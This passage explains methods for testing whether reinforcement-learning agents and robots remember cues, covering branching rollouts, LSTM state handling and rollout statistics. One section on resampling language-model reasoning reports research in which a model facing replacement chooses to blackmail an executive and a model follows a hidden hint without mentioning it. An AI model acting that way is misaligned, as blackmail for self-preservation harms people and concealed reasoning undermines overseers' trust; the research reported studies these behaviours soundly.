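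Agents built on language models need the same care, although their memory is mostly text. *SPROUT* (2026) trains software-engineering agents by branching from earlier points in failed attempts. After each turn, it saves the filesystem and the agent's context, which is the text given to the model. If the two came from different turns, the context might include an edit that is missing from the restored files. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer over the saved files, so branches can't interfere with one another.

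*SPROUT* doesn't save the virtual machine's working memory, because it branches only between turns and restarts the tools each time. Restarting the tools would not be enough for an agent in a web browser, where part of the state exists only in the running program. For such agents, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the running processes, including the browser's memory.

An analyst can't rewind a physical robot. Déletang and colleagues note that a realistic simulation may not exist for agents that act in the real world, and that an analyst may have only limited use of one for proprietary systems. Without rewinding, an analyst can still run the displacement test by pushing the robot in a random half of its episodes and comparing the two halves. Seeing the same effect will take more episodes, because the pushed and unpushed episodes don't branch from a shared past.

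### When the agent's memory is reset with the world

An experimenter who restores the world perfectly can still erase the agent's memory, because common software libraries clear it at the start of each episode. PyTorch's *Recurrent state lifecycle* explains that TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library, flags the first step after every reset, and that the LSTM module replaces its incoming memory with zeros wherever that flag is true. If the experimenter rewinds by calling the reset function and then overwriting the agent's position, the agent will be in the right place with a blank memory.

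SB3 Contrib leaves more of this to the user, whose program passes the LSTM's state into each prediction, along with a flag for whether an episode has just started. To continue a branch, the program must pass in the saved state and set the flag to false. The library's own example starts with no state and the flag set to true, which is correct only for a new episode.

In the floor-memory test, this mistake could reverse the conclusion about agent a. After seeing grass and being pushed to the right, the agent would have no trace of the grass in its memory, so it could not use the cue to return to the left. If it followed whatever wall it saw, it would look exactly like agent b. The unpushed branch might not reveal the error, because an agent with a blank memory could still follow the left-hand wall to the left end.

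Besides making an agent forget, a blank memory can make its outputs unreliable. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019), drawing on work by Kapturowski and colleagues, describes recurrent networks whose outputs are highly inaccurate for the first few steps after their state is set to zero. Some networks recover given enough steps, but an agent pushed near the end of a short corridor may not have enough left.

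The opposite mistake is to let memory carry over when it shouldn't. According to PyTorch, if the flag is always false, the LSTM's state silently continues from one episode into the next, and this is hard to diagnose because the rewards still look plausible. Branching can also cause this mistake if the program saves a reference to the memory instead of a copy. The first branch may then overwrite the saved memory, so that the second branch begins with the memory the agent had at the end of the maze.

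A simple check catches most of these errors. The experimenter restores the saved state with the same random numbers, pushes nothing, and compares the new run with the original. The observations, memory values and action probabilities should match at every step, even if both runs end in the same place. It is reasonable to require an exact match in a gridworld. For agents that use browsers, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* compares observations and task results before and after restoring, and cautions that this doesn't prove the full state is identical, particularly when outside services are involved.

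### The results

Déletang and colleagues report the following probabilities.

| Situation | Outcome | Agent a (LSTM) | Agent b (no memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | Ends on the left | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | Ends on the right | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, no push | On the left partway | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Sand, no push | On the right partway | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | Ends on the left | 0.996 | 0.107 |
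| Sand, pushed to the left | Ends on the right | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Without a push, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. Their success rates differ most after sand, by less than two percentage points, and an analyst could easily attribute that difference to one agent being slightly better trained.

Agent a succeeds as often after a push as before, so the pushes had no measurable effect on where it ended up. The estimated success rate of 0.996 recurs so often that it probably means no failures, since the estimation method can't quite reach 1. Agent a also succeeds after both cues, which rules out a fixed habit of drifting to one side.

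Agent b went to the wrong end in about 89% of the runs with a push to the right and in over 99% of those with a push to the left. It consistently went to the end on the side it had been pushed to, as wall-following predicts. If the push had simply confused it, it would have gone to each end about half the time.

The first four rows also suggest that agent a could recover after straying to the wrong side. After grass, it was on the right-hand side partway in 1.6% of undisturbed runs but finished at the wrong end in only 0.4%, so at least three quarters of the runs in which it strayed must have ended correctly. Agent b strayed after grass in 0.9% of runs and failed in 1.0%, as expected if straying usually led to failure. But these percentages represent only a handful of runs, and it would be unwise to rely on these rows alone.

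### Why agent b sometimes recovered

Agent b still reached the correct end in 10.7% of runs after a push to the right, but in only 0.4% after a push to the left, although the two results should be symmetric. The 0.4% probably means that it never recovered, for the same reason that 0.996 probably means no failures. Déletang and colleagues do not explain the 10.7%.

Memory can't explain this, because agent b has none. Perhaps its policy is less reliable beside the right-hand wall, where an occasional random move might take it to the left. The undisturbed runs allow a rough test. After sand, agent b was on the right partway through 98.5% of runs and ended on the left in 2.3% of all runs. So it went left at most 0.023/0.985, or about 2.3%, of the time when it had reached the right-hand side by itself, compared with 10.7% when it had been pushed there. Each figure comes from at least a couple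 of hundred runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

If the agent is reactive, it must therefore have seen something different in the two situations, either at that moment or soon afterwards. $P$ records only which half of the corridor the agent is in. In some runs, a push might have left it one tile short of the wall, where it couldn't see the wall, or in a row it seldom reached on that side. Recording the exact tile would show whether this happened.

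The same figures give a rough value for $\Delta$, the effect of the cue with the agent's position held fixed. Déletang and colleagues pushed agents only to the side that conflicted with the cue, so the undisturbed runs have to substitute for pushes to the side that matched it. On the right, $\Delta$ is $0.996-0.004=0.992$ for agent a and $0.107-0.023=0.084$ for agent b. On the left, it is 0.992 for agent a and about $-0.006$ for agent b.

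The true value for agent b is zero, so its reading of 0.084 is an error produced by the test itself. The error hardly matters next to 0.992, but it would be important for an agent that scored 0.1, which someone might otherwise report as having a weak memory.

### What the agent without memory contributes

Agent b's failure shows that the push worked. If Déletang and colleagues had tested only agent a, its recovery could have meant either that it remembered the cue or that the push had left some other trace of the cue in place. Agent b relied on a trace in the world, and the push made that trace misleading. If agent b had also recovered, the experimenters would have known that the world still contained the cue in some form.

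The test works only if the control succeeds before the push. An agent b that had never learned the maze would also have failed afterwards, but its failure would not have been evidence about walls. Shchendrigin and colleagues instead use their memoryless agent to show what score is possible by guessing. They tuned each agent separately for each environment, so a low score is less likely to be due to poor settings.

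Agent b is an imperfect control because it was trained separately from agent a, and the two might have learned to use different traces. Its failure shows that the push disrupted whatever agent b relied on, but agent a could in principle have used something else in the maze. Such an alternative is hard to imagine in a bare corridor with a view of one tile, but easy to imagine in a furnished room seen through a camera, where the failure of a memoryless control would be weaker evidence.

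An LSTM also lets an agent keep track of time, as well as remember a cue. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) describes a case in which this made a comparison of success rates misleading. On a task in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid environments, an LSTM agent beat a memoryless one by 17 to 42 percentage points on new maps in all three pilot runs. But a memoryless network as large as the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it when given the number of the current time step. The extra size made no measurable difference without the time step, so most of the LSTM's apparent memory advantage came from knowing the time.

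This explanation doesn't apply to agent a's recovery. The push came after three steps whichever cue the agent had seen, so it could not have worked out which way to go by counting steps. It could have used the count to decide when to turn, though, so a version of agent b with a clock would have been a closer match for agent a.

Agent b is a control, but it is also an interesting example of unplanned off-loading. Martin and colleagues later wrote that there was no empirical evidence that reinforcement-learning agents externalise memory. That is fair only under their definition, which is about the number of weights, because agent b had already externalised memory in the ordinary sense.

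### Limits that the experimenters acknowledge

Déletang and colleagues concede that a person has to come up with each hypothesis. They pushed the agents sideways because they suspected that the nearest wall might serve as a memory. They could not have got that idea from the procedure itself, and if agent b had used some other trace, they would have had to think of that one too. When discussing their separate experiment with the pill and the coloured floor, they remark that finding out which feature an agent relies on can be much harder than discovering that it doesn't rely on the intended one.

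They also describe the method as labour-intensive. For every new question, the analyst has to choose the variables, draw the causal model, build the intervention and interpret the answers. This is manageable for a corridor and one binary cue, but an agent in a large building might leave information in doors it has opened, objects it has moved or the direction it faces, and each of these needs its own intervention.

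The table gives single probabilities, without intervals, for one trained agent of each kind. The difference between 0.996 and 0.107 is large enough that intervals would hardly change the conclusion about these two agents. But more rollouts of agent a can't show whether another LSTM agent, trained from a different random start, would also remember the cue.

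## Estimating probabilities from repeated rollouts

The 0.107 in the floor-memory results is an estimate of how often agent b would reach the left end if the experimenters kept pushing it to the right after grass. They ran the simulation many times and counted how often the agent ended on the left, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. In principle they could have calculated the probability exactly, because the network outputs a probability for every move, but this would have been much harder. They would have had to add up the probabilities of all the paths that end on the left, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

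### From counts to a probability

One rollout gives one outcome, such as "left". If $n$ of $N$ independent rollouts end on the left, the obvious estimate of the probability $p$ is $\hat p=n/N$. A second batch of rollouts would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 rollouts and 0.025 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value in about 95% of batches if $N$ is large and $p$ is not too close to 0 or 1.

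The method is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. If an agent succeeds in all three rollouts, $\hat p$ is 1 and the estimated standard error is 0, even though three rollouts cannot prove that the agent never fails.

Déletang and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate, which avoids this. They began with a flat Dirichlet prior, an initial assumption that every possible set of probabilities is equally plausible. With only two outcomes, this is a flat Beta distribution, in which $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After $N$ rollouts with $K$ possible outcomes, of which $n_k$ were of type $k$, the average of the updated distribution is

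$$\frac{n_k+1}{N+K}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Three successes in three rollouts then give an estimate of 4/5 instead of 1. The imaginary rollouts matter less as real ones accumulate, but they always keep the estimate below 1.

### Why a push needs its own rollouts

An experimenter can't estimate the effect of a push from undisturbed rollouts, even a thousand of them, because everything after the push is a new branch with few or no counts. With no counts, the formula still gives $(0+1)/(0+2)=0.5$, which is easy to mistake for a finding that the agent recovers half the time.

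Déletang and colleagues ran new rollouts from the states that their interventions created and estimated the later probabilities separately. An intervention doesn't need new rollouts if it only repeats something the simulator already does. For example, the cue is already grass in half of all episodes, so those episodes show what follows from setting it to grass.

### What 0.996 means

The prior probably explains why five of agent a's six results in the floor-memory experiment are exactly 0.996. Déletang and colleagues don't publish the number of rollouts behind each cell of their table. If chance divided 1,000 rollouts between the two cues, and between pushing and not pushing, each combination would have received about 250. The formula then gives these values:

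| Successes in 250 rollouts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 251/252 = 0.996 |
| 26 | 27/252 = 0.107 |
| 0 | 1/252 = 0.004 |

These are the only three values in the results for pushed agents. The counts are still inferred, and numbers other than 250 also fit. An agent with no failures would score 0.996 in any cell with 221 to 283 rollouts, but 0.999 in a cell with 1,000. Some of agent b's undisturbed results don't fit 250 exactly, which is unsurprising if chance decided the size of each cell.

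So 0.996 may be the highest score possible with this prior and sample size. Agent a's score of 0.984 for being on the left partway after grass would then mean that it strayed in three of 250 rollouts and recovered each time.

An agent can complete 250 rollouts without failing and still have a nonzero failure rate. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes would do this about 8% of the time. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^{250}$, which drops to 5% when $q$ is about 0.012. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1.2%. For $N$ rollouts without a failure, this limit is approximately $3/N$.

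### Intervals and sample sizes

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify their uncertainty and that too few rollouts could lead an analyst to underestimate how often an agent fails. They recommend reporting confidence intervals. With the inferred counts, the 95% interval for agent b's recovery after a push to the right is about 7% to 15%. For the cells with no failures or no recoveries, a two-sided interval extends 1.5 percentage points from 0% or 100%, slightly more than the 1.2 points above because it allows for error in both directions.

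*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice in a study of software that takes over when a simulated robot gets stuck. The detector missed none of 208 failures, but the paper reports that its true miss rate could be as high as 2%.

The number of rollouts needed to compare two probabilities depends mostly on how far apart they are. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

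$$N\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Probabilities to tell apart | Rollouts per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 17 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 385 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1,560 |
| 0.996 and 0.977 | 575 |

The last row shows the difference between agents a and b after sand when nobody pushes them. Detecting it would take more than a thousand rollouts in total, and would show only that one agent succeeds slightly more often. After a push to the left, five rollouts of each agent would nearly always be enough to tell them apart.

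More rollouts reduce only random error. The false reading of 0.084 for the cue's effect on agent b has a standard error of about 0.02, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.13 and excludes the true value of zero. A million rollouts would make the interval very narrow, but it would still be centered around 0.084.

A test with very few rollouts would detect almost no differences, so failing to detect one is not enough to claim that a push makes no difference. Sheng and colleagues call two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between them lies within five percentage points of zero, a margin they set in advance. Agent a would easily meet that standard if it had no failures in 250 rollouts with a push and none in 250 without.

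### Pairing rollouts, and how pairs drift apart

Some mazes are harder than others, and some runs are luckier. If a rollout with a push and one without share the same maze and the same luck, these effects largely cancel in the difference between them. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the agent succeeds with the push and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_0$ be the same without the push. With $M$ pairs, the variance of the estimated difference, which is its standard error squared, is

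$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{1}{M}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_0)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)\big)$$

The last term is zero for independent runs and reduces the variance when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) expresses this benefit as an effective sample size. When both conditions have similar variances and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, $r$ paired runs give about as precise an estimate as $r/(1-\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, matching that precision without pairing would take about ten times as many runs. In Sharma's economic simulation, with 22 seeds, correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of inequality, the estimated effect of a policy was −0.039 with or without pairing, but pairing narrowed the 95% interval from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027].

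Using the same seed for both branches often does not give them the same random events. An ordinary random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from each seed, and each part of the program takes the next number when it needs one. Suppose a maze has a slippery floor, and the program draws an extra number whenever the agent steps sideways, to decide whether it slips. The undisturbed agent walks straight ahead and uses one number per step, while the pushed agent uses an extra number when it steps sideways to get back to its wall. From then on, the pushed agent's moves depend on different random numbers from the corresponding moves in the other branch.

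*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in disease simulations, where two runs with the same seed quickly become uncorrelated after they first differ. Its solution is to give every kind of decision its own random number generator and reset it to a known point at each time step, so that an extra draw in one place can't shift the others. In some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

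Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, go further and do away with the running sequence. They compute each random number directly from the seed $s$ and a label for the event that uses it:

$$U_e=g(s,\text{label}_e)$$

The label might be "agent's move, step 12". The agent's move at step 12 then gets the same random number in both branches, regardless of how many numbers the program has already drawn.

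The experimenter still has to decide which events count as the same. A pushed agent may take several extra steps to cross the corridor, so at step 12 it could still be walking while the undisturbed agent is already at the junction. Labelling moves by time step matches the two step-12 moves, while labelling them by location matches the two turns at the junction. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a choice about what the comparison means, which no program can make automatically. They also point out that runs with mismatched random numbers still give correct averages for each condition. The experimenter loses precision and the ability to say what would have happened in one particular episode without the push.

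The agent's own randomness is easy to overlook. Sheng and colleagues ran the robot three times from each seed without intervening, and the outcomes differed for 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. The simulator was deterministic, but the robot's policy sampled its actions using an unseeded source of randomness. When they seeded that source too, all three runs had the same outcome for each of the 100 seeds they checked.

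Experimenters can't fix the random events around a physical robot. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compares two ways of computing a robot's actions and finds them equivalent in most simulated tests, but the same comparison on real robots was too noisy to establish equivalence.

### Counting the outcomes that flip

Pairs of success and failure fit in a small table. These numbers are invented, for an agent that sometimes fails even when undisturbed:

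| | Correct with push | Wrong with push |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without push | 70 | 9 |
| Wrong without push | 1 | 20 |

The agent succeeds in 79 of 100 rollouts without the push and 71 with it, a fall of eight percentage points. If these were 200 unrelated rollouts, a fall of that size would be unremarkable, with a *p*-value of about 0.19. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the push had no effect.) McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the ten pairs in which the outcome flipped. If the push had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one is

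$$p=2\cdot\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}}=\frac{22}{1024}\approx 0.02$$

*NeutronGym* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on the design of scientific instruments, uses this exact calculation because the chi-square approximation is unreliable when there are few flips. It also reports the number of flips with each *p*-value, so readers can see how few episodes a result may depend on. When two agents attempt the same tasks in unmatched episodes, it uses Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume pairs.

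McNemar's test detects only a net change, so it can miss a push that changes the outcome of every episode. For example, a wall-follower that misreads the cue half the time succeeds in half its episodes when undisturbed. A push to the opposite wall turns every success into a failure and every failure into a success, so the success rate is still one half. In 100 pairs there are about 50 flips in each direction, and the test detects no effect, even though the table shows that the push determined where the agent went every time. Pairing also makes the estimated difference less precise here, because the outcomes are negatively correlated.

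The total number of flips is worth looking at only alongside the number that occur without a push. To measure this baseline, Sheng and colleagues reran every episode without intervening. On a block-hammering task, their software appeared to rescue 63.5% of failed episodes. But 43.2% of failed episodes also succeeded when the robot tried again without the software, so only about 20 percentage points of the apparent rescue rate were due to the software. If an agent's randomness is unseeded, 40% of outcomes could flip after a push even if the push had no effect.

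### Rollouts, starting situations and training runs

A thousand rollouts can come from a thousand different episodes, or from ten saved moments with a hundred continuations each. The second design has much less information about the agent's behaviour in general, because continuations from the same moment share the same maze, the same cue and the same memory. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, the effective number of rollouts is

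$$\frac{1000}{1+(100-1)\times 0.5}\approx 20$$

It still suits questions about that one moment.

The same problem affects paired tests. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) notes that pairs from repeated attempts at one task may not be independent, in which case the exact form of McNemar's test no longer has its stated error rate. Sheng and colleagues had 972 pairs per task, from 324 seeds with three repeats of each. They calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, in which they resampled the seeds with replacement 20,000 times, keeping each seed's three repeats together, and recomputed the result each time. On the hammering task, the net improvement was 13.5 percentage points, with an interval from 9.4 to 17.7.

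Even that interval may not cover all the variation. Sheng and colleagues ran the same 324 undisturbed episodes in eleven separate rounds with identical code, and the success rates spanned 14.5 percentage points. They would have expected a span of about 9 points if all the episodes were independent, and somewhat more given the repeated seeds. They don't know what caused the extra variation. Running the pushed and undisturbed episodes in the same session is therefore safer than comparing new results with an old baseline.

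Training adds another level. Suppose an experimenter trains $A$ agents with the same method, tests each in $S$ starting situations and runs $R$ rollouts from each. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{A}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{AS}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{ASR}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that arises at that level. Running more rollouts reduces only the last term. With $A=1$, the first term stays at its full size, and the experimenter can't even estimate it.

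Even if Déletang and colleagues' rollouts proved that agent a remembers the cue, they would show this for only one of the agents that the same training might produce. At 95% confidence, one success out of one is compatible with as many as 95% of such agents failing to remember. If ten separately trained agents all remembered, that limit would fall to 26%, and 59 would all have to remember to bring it below 5%. A few dozen rollouts per agent are enough to see a large effect, so an experimenter with a fixed budget usually learns more by training additional agents than by running more rollouts.

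Differences between training runs can be large. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested five separate agents on a simulated driving task. The worst crashed about once in 200 episodes and the best about once in 2,700.

### Failures too rare to count

An agent that will run for millions of episodes may need a failure rate far below 1.2%, the upper bound that 250 rollouts without a failure establish with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 rollouts without a failure. Pushing the agent to the wrong side of the corridor doesn't help estimate this rate, because it shows what the agent does there but not how often it ends up there.

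Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Of their five agents, the one with the median failure rate fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a test of the same length would still have had roughly a 6% chance of producing no falls.

They used importance sampling, which tests difficult cases more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of a starting condition $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

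$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent forgets its cue only in mazes with very long corridors, which make up one maze in 1,000, and fails in half of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.0005, so 1,000 ordinary rollouts would probably contain at most one failure. If the experimenter instead gives half of the test mazes very long corridors, about 250 of 1,000 rollouts will fail. Each failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 0.00003. Ordinary sampling would need well over half a million rollouts to match that precision.

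Hard cases are difficult to identify in advance. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict failures, using records of the agent from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, then took 750 rollouts instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. This works only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions. If it has a new weakness, the test will rarely include the situations that expose it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

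Later work has kept the basic method and added safeguards. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a "defensive mixture" to limit the weights. If a tenth of the test cases come from the natural distribution, for instance, no weight can exceed ten. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to a robot that fails about once in 2,800 rollouts. It also covers tests that alter the situation at every step, where the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. Twenty steps with a weight of two each give a rollout a weight of over a million, so a single rollout could dominate the estimate.

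Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and branches from promising rollouts instead. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes scoring each rollout by how close it has come to the rare event and concentrating computation on the closest ones. In a simple version with fixed stages, suppose that one rollout in ten drifts to the middle of the corridor, one in ten of the branches from there reaches the wrong wall, and one in ten of the branches from the wall ends at the wrong end. The overall probability is then $0.1^3=0.001$, and a few hundred rollouts per stage are enough to estimate it.

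Splitting suits a simulator that can already save its state and branch from it, but it needs a good measure of closeness to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses how much the efficiency of splitting depends on where the stages begin and end. For memory failures, position could be a poor measure. An agent that has just forgotten the cue may still be walking beside the correct wall, so a program that measures position would class it as safe.

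### Resampling a model's reasoning

Researchers have applied the same branching to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. To restart from a point in the reasoning, the experimenter gives the model the original question and the text it had written up to that point, then lets it continue.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used repeated rollouts to measure how much each sentence affected the final answer in 20 written solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence and compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than those that carried out calculations. An earlier method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate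 answer, had made the calculations look most important, even though many of them followed almost inevitably from a plan the model had already chosen.

With 100 continuations, the estimated probability of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of five percentage points, so this design can miss small effects. The comparison also uses only continuations in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning, so very few of the 100 remain if the model nearly always repeats the same idea.

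The model may also restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, just as an agent pushed away from its wall may walk back to it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. In its fictional scenario, a model that is about to be replaced can blackmail an executive. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

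In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of the model's reasoning in those cases into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they copied more of the text, so the hint still influenced the answer through the written reasoning.

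Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it requires. With 100 continuations per sentence, 20 solutions averaging 144 sentences require nearly 300,000 continuations. To study how a model judges job applications, they instead generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, with only one continuation from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. A single continuation is almost useless for measuring the effect of one sentence, but the average covers many pieces of reasoning, so it better reflects how the model usually responds to that kind of sentence.

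## Measuring partial and fading memory: robots in a double T-maze

In the floor-memory test, the LSTM agent recovered from nearly every push and the reactive agent from almost none. An agent can also recover only some of the time, because it uses both its position and its internal memory or because it easily loses that memory. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, found such a case among the simulated robots that Pezzulo and Nolfi later described. Carvalho and Nolfi moved the robots off course and held them there for up to three seconds to see how recovery changed with the delay.

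### Two lights and four destinations

In the double T-maze, a central corridor leads to a junction, and each arm leads to another junction, which makes four possible destinations. In the central corridor, the robot passes two green lights, each on the left or the right. The first light gives the correct turn at the first junction, and the second gives the turn at the next. The corridor lengths and the robot's starting position and heading vary from trial to trial, so a fixed sequence of movements would not work.

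Carvalho and Nolfi compared three neural controllers. The simple controller (S) connects the sensors directly to the two wheel motors, so it is reactive. The continuous controller (C) adds six internal neurons, each of which carries over part of its own previous activation. The continuous recurrent controller (CR) also connects those six neurons to one another.

Carvalho and Nolfi evolved the connection weights in populations of 20. In each generation, every controller produced one mutated copy, which replaced the worst controller in the population if it scored higher. The score depended only on how close the robot finished to the correct destination. Each experiment ran for 4,000 generations, and they repeated it ten times for each type of controller, starting from different random weights.

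The best S robot reached the correct destination in 71.7% of 600 undisturbed trials, the best C robot in 92.8% and the best CR robot in 96.3%. A robot that used only one of the lights could be right in at most half the trials, so even the reactive robot carried information about both. Carvalho and Nolfi report no significant difference between C and CR (*p* = 0.308), although these success rates over 600 trials each would give a *p*-value of about 0.01.

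### How position and heading carry the cue

After two lights on the right, the S robot moves to the far right of the corridor. It turns right at the junction because the right-hand wall is nearer, comes out on the right side of the next corridor, and turns right again. After a light on the right and then one on the left, it moves right and then back toward the centre. It still turns right at the first junction, but because it starts the turn closer to the centre, it comes out on the left side of the next corridor and turns left.

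Carvalho and Nolfi describe this using basins of attraction. An attractor is a state or path that a system settles into over time, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, much as rain falling on one side of a ridge drains into the same river. For the S robot, a starting point is a position and a heading, and there are four basins, one for each destination. The robot only has to enter the basin for the correct destination while it can see the lights. After that, its ordinary reactions to the walls keep it there and correct small errors in its course.

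The correction often failed when the lights were on the left and then the right, because noise carried the S robot across a weak boundary between two basins. The robot ended at the left-left destination in 46.7% of those trials.

To check that position determined the route, Carvalho and Nolfi placed the S robot at the end of the first corridor in many positions and headings. Its destination depended mainly on its position across the corridor and to a lesser extent on its heading. They also trained a small network to predict the destination from the robot's position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction. The network was right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common destinations. Placing the robot is stronger evidence than the prediction, because a robot that remembers the lights might also move along the side where it saw them, and its position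 would then predict its destination without determining it.

The C and CR robots also took a different path through the maze for each destination. Their internal neurons helped them steer more consistently. A metre before the lights, the variance of their position across the corridor was about a third of the S robot's, so they could enter the correct basin more easily.

### Moving a robot into the wrong basin

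In the displacement test, the simulator moved the robot once per trial, changing its position and heading together so that neither still reflected the cue. The move took place at one of four lines: 40 centimetres before the first junction, 40 centimetres after it, in the middle of the second corridor, or 40 centimetres before the second junction. Before the first junction, the simulator picked one of the three wrong basins at random. After that junction, only one wrong basin remained. The simulator then either released the robot immediately or held it in place for one or three seconds. The results come from 2,400 trials.

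| Best robot of each type | Correct when undisturbed | Recovered, no hold | Recovered, 1-second hold | Recovered, 3-second hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (reactive) | 71.7% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| C (continuous) | 92.8% | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| CR (recurrent) | 96.3% | 60% | 20% | None |

The displaced S and C robots went to the destination of their new basin in 98% of cases. S was more consistent when displaced than when undisturbed, perhaps because the simulator placed it well inside the new basin.

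A higher success rate does not show that a robot remembered the lights. C, which has internal memory, succeeded about 21 percentage points more often than the reactive robot, but after it was displaced, its new position determined where it went. C's behaviour depended on its memory, which helped it to steer and filter out noise, but the test found no sign that it used any memory of the cue to choose a destination.

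The CR robot used a hybrid strategy. Like the others, it took up a different position for each pair of lights, but it could also use information held in its internal neurons to return to its original basin after being displaced. Recordings from the first junction show it steering back toward its original path.

### What the recovery curve measures

Recovery rates of 60%, 20% and zero look like a fading memory. To read them that way, an experimenter first needs to know how often a robot with no usable memory of the cue would recover, and how often the robot would succeed without any displacement. If $R(h)$ is the recovery rate after a hold of $h$ seconds, a simple rescaled measure is

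$$M(h)=\frac{R(h)-R_{\text{no memory}}}{R_{\text{undisturbed}}-R_{\text{no memory}}}$$

$M$ is about 0.62 with no hold, 0.19 after one second and zero after three, taking 0.02 as the value for a robot without memory (based on the S robot) and 0.963 for the undisturbed CR robot. It falls by a factor of about three in the first second. At that rate it would be about 0.02 after three seconds, so the data are consistent with an exponential decline, though many other curves would also fit three points.

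$M$ also doesn't measure how much of the memory is left in any one trial. A recovery rate of 20% could mean that the memory was still strong in a fifth of trials and gone in the rest, or that it was weak in all of them and only occasionally outweighed what the robot sensed. Fading can't explain the initial drop from 96% to 60%, since no time had passed. The robot may have been unable to steer back from some positions, or its memory may have been too weak to outweigh its sensing of the nearby walls.

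Confusion could also explain part of the 60%. A robot that turned at random after being displaced would be right a quarter of the time if moved before the first junction and half the time if moved later. If the trials were divided equally among the four lines, it would recover in about 44% of trials. The recorded paths back to the original route count against this explanation, as does the fact that the same displacements did not make S or C behave randomly. Separate recovery rates for each line would have been more convincing.

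The CR robot's recoveries are another reason not to treat the curve as the lifetime of a memory of the lights. With equal numbers of trials at each line, perfect recovery at two lines would give only 50%, so the robot must have recovered at three or more. At its stated top speed of 10 centimetres per second, it needs at least eight seconds to travel from the first line to the second. It could therefore still recover more than eight seconds after it last saw a light, but not after three seconds in the wrong place.

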